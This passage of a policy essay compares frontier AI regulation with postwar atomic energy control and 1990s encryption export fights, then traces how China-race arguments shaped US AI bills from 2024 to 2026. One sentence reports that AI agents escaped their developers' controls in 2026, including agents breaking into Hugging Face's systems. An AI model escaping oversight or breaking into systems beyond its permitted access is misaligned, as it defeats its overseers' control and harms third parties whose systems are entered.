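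Automation may remove even the researchers' leverage. Every frontier lab is trying to hand more of its research over to AI. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people may break under pressure, jhallard writes, but one that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research program would look more like a defense contractor, which the government has decades of experience managing. The essay suggests that the state might wait for that to happen. Whether AI can replace the last few dozen researchers is uncertain, but the trend makes it less likely that expertise will protect the labs indefinitely.

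### The scientists' revolt

The United States went through a similar contest over atomic research in 1945. That October, the Army backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have put the research under strict government control, possibly with officers in charge. Scientists at the wartime laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge revolted, saying that military control had been tolerable during the war but science now needed free discussion again. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they particularly resented the penalties for security violations, up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Some talked of breaking the Army's secrecy rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE*.

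They also argued that the country would lose its lead if it coerced scientists. *Atomic Energy Commission* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) quotes the physicist Enrico Fermi in support of the campaign. He said that scientists "cannot work for the government" without freedom, and that the United States would lose its scientific superiority if it tried to control research. Yet Fermi, like J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, was willing to accept the May–Johnson bill. The most famous experts were closer to the government than the younger ones who lobbied.

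The campaign had few resources. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a Washington office with a single secretary. But the scientists won over the League of Women Voters, a large federation of labor unions and the Farm Bureau, among others. According to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill and President Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put atomic energy under civilian control. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

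By then opponents had changed the bill a good deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, persuaded Vandenberg to add a military committee to advise the civilians. Late amendments added harsh secrecy rules. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been," in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

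U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) explains his mood. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and gave them nine more civilians as science advisers. But defense was the policy's "paramount objective". The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and nearly every plant that could make it in quantity. A serving officer had to run its weapons division, and if the military committee disliked a decision, the secretary of war or the navy could appeal to the president.

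The secrecy rules covered information about atomic weapons and fissionable material no matter who had discovered it, so a professor could produce a state secret without ever working for the state. Scientists had protested against a proposed penalty of ten years in prison, but the final law allowed the death penalty for passing on such secrets with intent to harm the country. Congress did not remove the death penalty until 1969, according to the statute's notes on govinfo, the government's document site.

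### How the military got the bombs

In the commission's early days, many of the scientists had gone back to their universities and research at Los Alamos had slowed. In 1947 the country had fissile material for 13 bombs, none of them ready to drop, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, estimates that an attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to prepare. This is decent evidence for the argument about skills, since the government owned all the plants and plutonium but still couldn't use them quickly. But the effect was temporary, because as the Cold War set in, the civilian commission's main job became making material and designing weapons for the military. The stockpile reached about 1,000 bombs by 1953 and about 18,000 by 1961.

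The commission's staff also had physical custody of the bombs. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, fought for this because he thought the armed forces were too eager to use them. He also had a practical argument, because the early bombs were delicate and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, believed they were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. For a few years, the need for expertise kept the bombs out of military hands.

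Truman mostly agreed with Lilienthal. He said the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people," and distrusted officers who treated it as an ordinary weapon. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, he let the military hold no complete bombs before 1951 and never more than nine after that, all on Guam. He ordered the first transfer during the Korean War without consulting the commission. Gordon Dean, then its chairman, saw the transfer as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the country's reserve.

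Wellerstein describes the military gaining custody through a long series of small decisions, each of which moved a few more weapons or parts of weapons to it, rather than through any one decision to abolish civilian custody. In 1955 President Eisenhower still kept the largest hydrogen bombs with the commission. In 1956 he gave the military some of those too, and agreed that in an emergency the whole stockpile would pass to it automatically. In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, Belk, a White House aide, sent the national security adviser a summary of the commission's own account in 1961. According to that account, the commission's last concerted effort to defend civilian control ended in the spring of 1956. By 1961 the commission held less than a tenth of the stockpile. Belk thought it still wanted custody and had made its case badly.

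None of this broke the law or required Eisenhower to suspend or repeal anything. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time," whenever he thought national defense required it.

The experts' practical control over the bombs had weakened too. Engineers made the bombs sturdy enough for ordinary soldiers to look after and built them with sealed cores, so the commission could no longer store the nuclear part separately from the rest, which the Air Force kept. In effect, the engineers built their own skill into the device. Wellerstein cautions that this wasn't inevitable, because designers could have kept the parts separable if anyone had made civilian custody a priority. AI companies are similarly building expert skill into their products when they train models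 to do their researchers' work.

By then the commission had also turned against its best-known adviser, Oppenheimer. He had chaired the committee of civilian scientists, which in 1949 advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it. In late 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and at a hearing the next spring a three-man board examined his old communist friendships and his advice about the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners agreed, four to one. His access would have expired the next day anyway. The government voided the decision in 2022.

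The hearing fits poorly with both arguments about experts. Oppenheimer had given leaders unwelcome advice on a technical question, and the government responded by choosing other advisers, such as Edward Teller, who wanted the hydrogen bomb and testified against him. Losing Oppenheimer didn't deprive the state of that bomb, which it had already tested in 1952. The agency that revoked his security clearance was the civilian one that scientists had campaigned to create.

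### Did the commission prevent, delay or limit anything?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 didn't prevent securitization, and perhaps nothing could have by then, because the bomb had been a secret military project from the start. The Act made exceptional wartime measures, including secrecy and a state monopoly, permanent under civilian management. Putting a civilian agency in charge isn't enough to return an issue to ordinary politics. The Atomic Energy Commission worked under an ordinary statute and outside the armed forces, but secrecy kept most of its important decisions from the public and the courts.

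The best argument for civilian custody is that it delayed military control of the bombs. Civilians held nearly all of them through the Berlin blockade of 1948 and most of the Korean War, when the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and some commanders wanted to use them. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude in that period could have been disastrous. He can't prove it, since the main evidence is that the bombs weren't used, and Truman might have refused to use them whoever stored them. The statute gave the commission custody by default, and Truman chose to leave it there, but the default did little to stop a later president from choosing otherwise.

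Some limits did last. Even after the armed forces had the bombs, they could use them only with the president's authority, though Eisenhower gave some commanders permission in advance for certain emergencies. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a history of nuclear custody, dates a return to tighter civilian control to 1959–62. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which restored a little of the control that civilians had lost through engineering. A 1954 law also allowed private companies to use nuclear material under license, ending the state's monopoly on atomic energy while the military was taking over the bombs.

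### Why encryption went the other way

Forty years later, security officials lost a fight over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States had long classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and for much of the 1990s American companies could freely export only weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10²⁶ times as much work as a 40-bit one.

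The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI wanted to keep wiretapping. In 1993 the White House promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held a copy of every key. At the time, federal prosecutors were investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad over the internet.

Experts gradually weakened this policy in several ways. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could get around the Clipper chip's key system, and few people bought the chip anyway. Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued and persuaded a federal judge that computer code counts as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Software companies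 were losing foreign sales and lobbied Congress, where a majority of the House sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The Clinton administration gave in before the bill passed, and from January 2000 companies could export strong encryption to most of the world after a single technical review.

A 1996 National Research Council report addressed the claim that only insiders could judge encryption policy. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received classified briefings, and those thirteen concluded that the country could debate the policy without the classified material.

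The table compares encryption with atomic weapons and frontier AI on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Almost none | Strong and growing | Very strong |
| Foreign supply | None until 1949 | Hundreds of foreign products | Chinese models about three months behind |
| A single decisive weapon | Yes | No | Disputed |
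| What a user needs | State-owned plants | An ordinary computer | Data centers for the best models |

Foreign supply probably did most to lower Δp in the encryption dispute. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the controls kept American companies out of a market while anyone who wanted encryption could still get it. Commercial demand raised K, because rich companies stood to lose and banks and shoppers needed security online. V had also fallen, because the Soviet Union was gone and no official could plausibly argue that whoever exported the best encryption would dominate the world.

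Frontier AI is in commercial demand, as encryption was. Foreign supply is harder to judge, because a three-month gap is small for a software company but may be large for a military. The main uncertainty is whether AI will be a decisive weapon. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, AI resembles the nuclear bomb in this respect, which matters most to realists, and commercial demand won't prevent a state takeover. Leicht thinks AI is easier to lock down than encryption because the best models need data centers that officials can locate, whereas a student could run Zimmermann's encryption program at home.

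Even the victory over encryption controls was partial. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had continued to weaken commercial encryption in secret. Companies, researchers and courts had loosened a public rule, but they couldn't contest a program they didn't know about.

### Cowen's case for leaving it to security officials

All of this assumes that the security agencies have to get their expertise from outside. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks they already have enough of it. In March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, he described an informal system of AI regulation that he thought had worked fairly well. AI companies tell security officials how their models are progressing. The companies know that an alarmed official could go to the president and Congress, and that stricter rules would probably follow, so they try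 to show that their products are reasonably safe.

Cowen prefers this to legislation because he believes that security officials understand AI better than Congress, where most members know little about it, and that laws go out of date too quickly. A statute written in 2024 would have barely covered AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because few outsiders were worried about them then. Two years later they were the main concern. He doesn't regard the arrangement as undemocratic, since it stays within rules that Congress has passed.

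He is probably right about Congress, at least on average, but it is less clear that the rest of the government understands AI well enough. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, had lost about a third of its staff to budget cuts. They add that companies may not disclose what the models they use internally can do, which leaves officials unsure how capable the most advanced models are. They want the president to survey the labs every quarter under the Defense Production Act. If officials needed a survey to find out what the labs had, the quiet conversations can't have told them everything.

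A deeper objection is that officials can understand AI without being accountable for how they regulate it. Suppose an official who knows AI thoroughly tells a company in private that its next model worries him, and the company delays it. He may be right, but nobody outside the conversation can check his reasons, the company has no written decision to challenge, and its competitors don't know what standard they have to meet. He could also let a dangerous model through because his own agency wants to use it. The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of expertise but a similar conflict of interest, because it had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave the regulation to a separate agency.

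Cowen concedes that the informal system can't last, because someone eventually demands a formal answer about what is allowed. He thinks the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already moved the country in that direction, and he would have liked the two sides to settle it privately. But a private settlement would have hidden their disagreement about surveillance and autonomous weapons from Congress and the voters. Those are policy questions, and technical experts have no special authority on them.

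Congress can also develop its own expertise. Few of its members understood atomic physics in 1946, so the Atomic Energy Act set up a joint committee of both houses, entitled to full information from the commission. The committee became knowledgeable and powerful, though it mostly pressed for more weapons. McMahon, who had written the law that put civilians in charge, chaired it in 1949, when he urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of Oppenheimer's committee.

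## How has the race with China shaped US legislation on AI?

Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima, but four years after the release of ChatGPT it has passed no law on frontier AI. Some critics blame rivalry framing, which presents AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China. Companies and politicians have used this framing against regulation since at least 2018, but showing that it decided any particular outcome is harder. Every bill also had opponents with reasons unrelated to China, and some states passed laws despite the framing.

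### How rivalry became an argument against regulation

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is the fullest history of how American companies used this news. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

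Mark Zuckerberg used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that faced different rules. Congress had no AI safety bill for him to oppose, so he was arguing against regulation in general.

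Defense contractors used the same rivalry to ask for more government spending. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration also used the rivalry to justify the chip export controls of October 2022, which heavily regulated American companies. People who agreed that there was a race still disagreed about what to regulate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the controls tightened because China might otherwise build powerful AI first, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world.

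From 2024, appeals to the race with China mainly targeted safety laws. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks thought the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. OpenAI's submission to the White House on AI policy mentioned China more than thirty times, by Transformer's count, and gave beating China as a reason even for loosening copyright. In August 2025, an OpenAI executive and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million partly to oppose policies that would help China gain the lead.

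By 2026, some lobbyists were using China to discredit supporters of AI regulation. After Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused on catastrophic risks, so it has a stake in this dispute. Its quotations are easy to check, but its suggestion that the race is largely a fiction is more debatable. It notes that Beijing's main AI strategy never mentions artificial general intelligence and that China hasn't pooled its computing power to build it. Still, Chinese labs were only about three months behind in December 2026, and a country can lose customers or a military advantage to a rival that has no interest in superintelligence.

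### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

OpenAI (2024) was more restrained in its letter to the bill's sponsor. The company mentioned China once, to say that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage. It mainly argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle than a state.

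Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) never mentioned China. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it could miss small, specialized models that were just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model even if people used it only for basic tasks. He rejected the view, close to OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress didn't act.

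Newsom may have left his real reasons out of his veto message, but he hinted at a local motive when he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI quoted in its letter, had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. Nancy Pelosi and other members of the state's delegation in Congress also opposed the bill. Newsom could have worried about losing companies to Texas without thinking about China, and that worry seems to me a better explanation of the veto than the race does.

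### Ninety-nine to one

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill, and later made it a condition for receiving certain federal funds. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

Supporters of the moratorium on state AI rules relied heavily on the race with China. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies in the technology industry argued that the country needed the moratorium to stay ahead, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had told a House committee that state AI rules would weaken America's "geopolitical competitiveness and national security," and he proposed a moratorium as the remedy.

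On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Its opponents mostly didn't dispute that there was a race. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that they cared more about other issues. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defended state laws that protect children online and stop AI from imitating musicians. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former Trump press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in defending states' rights. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules and feared losing popular grants for internet access. The opponents also included forty state attorneys general and legislators from all fifty states, according to Inside Privacy.

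Senate Democrats also used the race to argue for their position. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would let Congress work on a national framework to accelerate American leadership.

The 99 votes to strike the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to it. A few days earlier, Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. Trump liked it, and Cruz thought it could have passed easily. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell. With little left to defend, even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium. The vote shows that arguments about competition with China couldn't save an unpopular measure after the deal to protect children and musicians had collapsed, not that 99 senators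 wanted AI regulation.

### California and New York legislate anyway

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering a narrower bill, SB 53, OpenAI again used the China argument with Newsom. OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race if state rules had held back the transistor. It said that Chinese companies probably wouldn't obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their competitors. It asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

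Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It omits SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted, since state officials may accept a comparable federal standard for incident reports.

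A plausible reason Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill is that SB 53 required much less of companies. Anthropic endorsed it, and an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto had recommended more transparency. He could also no longer expect Washington to act. Rivalry with China can't explain the different decisions, because talk of a race had grown louder by the time he signed SB 53. The objection he had stressed most can't explain them either, because SB 53 also identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them.

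New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against disasters that killed more than a hundred people or did over $1 billion in damage. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) cited competition with China as a reason for a federal moratorium and criticized RAISE as an attempt by one state to regulate a national industry.

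The more careful critics of RAISE relied little on the race with China. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, summarized one scholar's objections: the fines were badly scaled, the state's attorney general lacked resources, terms such as "unreasonable" were vague, and there might be too few auditors. Salib, himself skeptical of most AI regulation, replied that people could say much the same about almost any law. He argued that waiting for a better federal law made sense only if Congress was likely to pass one. He thought it wasn't, and eighteen months later Congress still hasn't passed one.

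He also thought states would copy one another's laws more readily than invent incompatible ones. That is roughly what happened when Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. Some of the changes weakened the bill, so the lobbying probably had some effect, but the changes also addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

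### Trump's order against state laws

After the Senate vote, supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again through the annual defense bill, which would seem a natural place for an argument about China, but they failed there too. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, reported that some Republicans had opposed the measure despite months of pressure from the president.

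Trump acted alone nine days later, signing an order on December 11, 2025, that directed his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold some federal funds from them. Matsui (2025), a Democratic representative from California, had criticized a leaked draft as an unprecedented effort to override state legislatures. After Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats introduced a bill to deny the administration any money to carry it out, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

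Trump justified the order by saying that the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that companies had to be free to innovate to win. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, instead described the order as support for industry lobbyists who wanted to avoid constraints. The two explanations are compatible, because the lobbyists had spent years telling the White House about the race. In the order, Trump also asked aides to draft a federal law that would replace state rules but leave child safety laws alone. That exception looks more like domestic politics than strategy, because it has nothing to do with China and Blackburn's objections in July explain it well.

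Sanders and Schneier seem to overstate the order's effect when they say it "neutered" the states. A president can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed RAISE about a week after the order. A court that reasoned as Justice Black did in the steel case might also count Congress's two refusals against the president.

### What official texts show about motives

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) seems at first to suggest that rivalry matters less than the lobbying implies. The study mapped word use in policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. The American texts included Biden's executive order.

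Guo and Zhang moved a window of fifteen words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair of terms by normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they only appear together. For example, if "safety" appears in 10% of windows and "robustness" in 5%, both would be expected to appear in 0.5% by chance. If both actually appear in 2%, that is four times as often as expected, and their score is 2 ÷ 5.64, or about 0.35. Guo and Zhang drew a network that linked terms with positive scores, with some exceptions to keep very common terms connected.

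In the American network, "risk" was linked to the largest share of other terms (a degree centrality of 0.388), followed by "AI" and "right" (both 0.367) and "privacy" (0.347). "Education", "employment" and "finance" scored highest on eigenvector centrality, which gives a term more weight if the terms it links to are well connected. The terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), while in the Chinese texts the word for safety, which also means security, was closest to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that American texts treat AI mainly as a risk that agencies and companies can manage sector by sector.

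The American result is less solid than its three decimal places suggest. A score of 0.388 corresponds to links with 19 of 49 other terms, and 0.367 to links with 18, so "risk" led by a single link. "Finance" appeared only six times in the American texts, and a few sentences listing economic sectors could explain its high score. The most frequent term was "automated system", a common phrase in Biden-era civil rights guidance, which suggests that such guidance made up much of a small collection.

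None of the 49 American terms that Guo and Zhang list refers to China, adversaries or a race. This is probably largely because they studied risk-management documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found many references to China because their texts included a national security commission's report.

Even a complete set of official texts wouldn't show why officials acted. An official may support a testing rule because he fears China but justify it in terms of "risk", because his legal authority requires that vocabulary. A governor may veto a bill to please donors but cite its thresholds as the reason. Companies make many of their arguments in private meetings, which leave no official text. A study of adopted policies would also miss any bills that failed because of rivalry framing, which is the effect that matters most here.

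Guo and Zhang also argue that their findings undermine the realist idea of competition over AI, because the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. That doesn't follow, because US officials can worry about biased hiring software and Chinese officials about unstable public opinion while their countries compete for the same chips and engineers.

### Congress in 2026

Congress produced many AI bills in 2026 and passed none on frontier models. The most ambitious was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on June 4, two days after Trump's order on voluntary model reviews. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with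 more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than fifty people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

In return, the draft would preempt, or override, state laws on how AI models are developed for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. The sponsors said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Obernolte presented the draft as a way to keep the United States in the lead, while Trahan presented it as a way to address national security threats without stifling innovation.

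The dispute that followed was mostly about whether federal law should preempt state law. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. In July, House members introduced a separate bill that took its audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An August op-ed in Fortune (2026) warned that preemption might derail legislation the country needed. This is a domestic dispute over federalism that would exist even if China had no AI industry.

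Pressure on Congress to act rose that summer after several AI developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before, but that the path to legislation was slow.

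House Speaker Mike Johnson resisted regulation, saying in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development. But the main bipartisan bills didn't propose a moratorium. Obernolte and Trahan wanted to require published safety plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models before deployment. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Johnson's argument would be a strong objection to a long pause, but it has little force against a requirement to publish safety plans.

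Trump's objection had less to do with China. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. This argument for presidential discretion would apply equally well to a technology in which America had no rival. Republican Senate leaders cited a crowded schedule and the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Roll Call reported that the senators hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their party lunch that week.

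The November midterms brought in members who wanted more AI regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said that they had an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation but would face a president who preferred a light touch and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Bills that the old Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

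House Democrats are working out their plans through an AI commission co-chaired by Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. Carson's group, ARI, expects the commission to help set the party's platform and has collected over 25,000 petitions urging it to oppose preemption. That could make a bargain with Republicans harder, since many of them want preemption more than anything else in the bill.

### Security as a reason for Congress to act

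In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued in December that Congress, and not just the states, must act decisively because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Opponents of regulation usually treat AI's importance to national security as a reason to leave companies alone. Mackenzie Arnold directs US policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Winter and Bullock also work. In August, LawAI (2026) quoted him calling for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

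This argument accepts the industry's own claim. OpenAI told California in 2024 that security risks were the federal government's responsibility. If so, that supports federal rules as much as it counts against state ones, and a company that rejects both is no longer arguing about which government should act. Among supporters of regulation, the law professor David Rubenstein takes the other side. In *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026), he argues that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, at least until Congress offers a federal law that would displace the state ones.

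Hawley already argues for his bill in similar terms. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, he called it modest and said the country needed something to track the national security risks. In September he said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted a firmer process so the testing would continue.

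Legislators who accept that AI is a security issue risk handing its oversight to a security agency. The bills of 2026 already differ on which agency should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which builds the country's nuclear weapons, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Trahan chose the Commerce Department so that AI safety would be out in the open "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." Congress faced the same choice in 1946, when it put civilians in charge of atomic energy but made defense their paramount objective. Advocates who win votes by stressing security may therefore get a federal law sooner, but one that does less to keep AI policy in civilian hands.

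### The timing problem

Realists expect rivalry with China to overturn civilian rules in some future crisis, but people can more easily use it to stop Congress from passing those rules. In the earlier illustration of the override model, leaders kept a law because they expected to gain only 2 by dropping it, against a domestic penalty of 5. Blocking the same law before it passes might carry a penalty of only 1, because nobody has to defy a statute, no company can sue, and few voters notice a bill that never reaches the floor. An expected gain of 2 would then be enough to block the law, though too small to overturn it.

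This would be a serious problem for advocates who want institutions in place before a crisis. But the China-race framing has often failed, even when companies backed it with a lot of money.

| Measure | What opponents of regulation needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | A governor's veto | Newsom vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state laws in the tax bill, 2025 | A vote of Congress | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
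| SB 53, 2025 | A governor's veto | Newsom signed it |
| Moratorium on state laws in the defense bill, 2025 | A vote of Congress | Republicans dropped it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | A governor's veto | Hochul signed an amended version |
| Federal frontier bills, 2026 | No new law | None had passed by early December |

Opponents of regulation failed both times they needed Congress to act. The many steps that make it hard to pass a safety law also make it hard to ban such laws. Voters haven't helped the opponents much either. AIPI's *New Polling* found that 81% of voters in closely contested House districts wanted guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation. But AIPI favors regulation, and this general question doesn't measure what people would give up to stay ahead of China.

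The failed attempts at preemption have also given Congress a reason to write federal safety rules. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explained in late 2025 that the first moratorium would have wiped out most state AI rules without replacing them. After it failed, anyone who wanted preemption would probably have to offer a substantive federal policy in exchange, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft tries to do. If it or a similar bill passes, companies that cited China in their campaign against state laws will have helped to produce a federal one.

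It is less clear how much the rivalry contributed to the lack of a federal law. Congress also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, for many reasons besides China, and Blackburn complained about that failure on the night of the 99–1 vote. The dispute over preemption, Trump's opposition and the shortage of floor time might have stopped the 2026 bills by themselves. Johnson's warning gave reluctant Republicans a respectable reason to wait, but many would probably have waited without it.

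Supporters of AI regulation have also overcome the argument about rivalry with China mostly in the states, where their victories do the least to forestall securitization. California's SB 53 can make a company publish its safety plan, but the state can't tell the Pentagon how to treat a model or require a president to explain an emergency order to Congress. Only a federal statute could do either, and its opponents succeed if Congress doesn't act.

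## What did security officials do in 2026, when Congress had passed no frontier AI law?

Between February and August 2026, the executive branch blacklisted one leading AI company, cut foreigners off from that company's best models, delayed a rival's launch, and wrote but didn't publish rules for future releases. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI that authorized any of this. Advocates of civilian regulation predict such improvisation when civilian institutions aren't ready, and 2026 provides the best evidence so far on that prediction. Asking which of these steps a civilian statute would have changed also helps test their remedy.

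### The Pentagon blacklists a supplier

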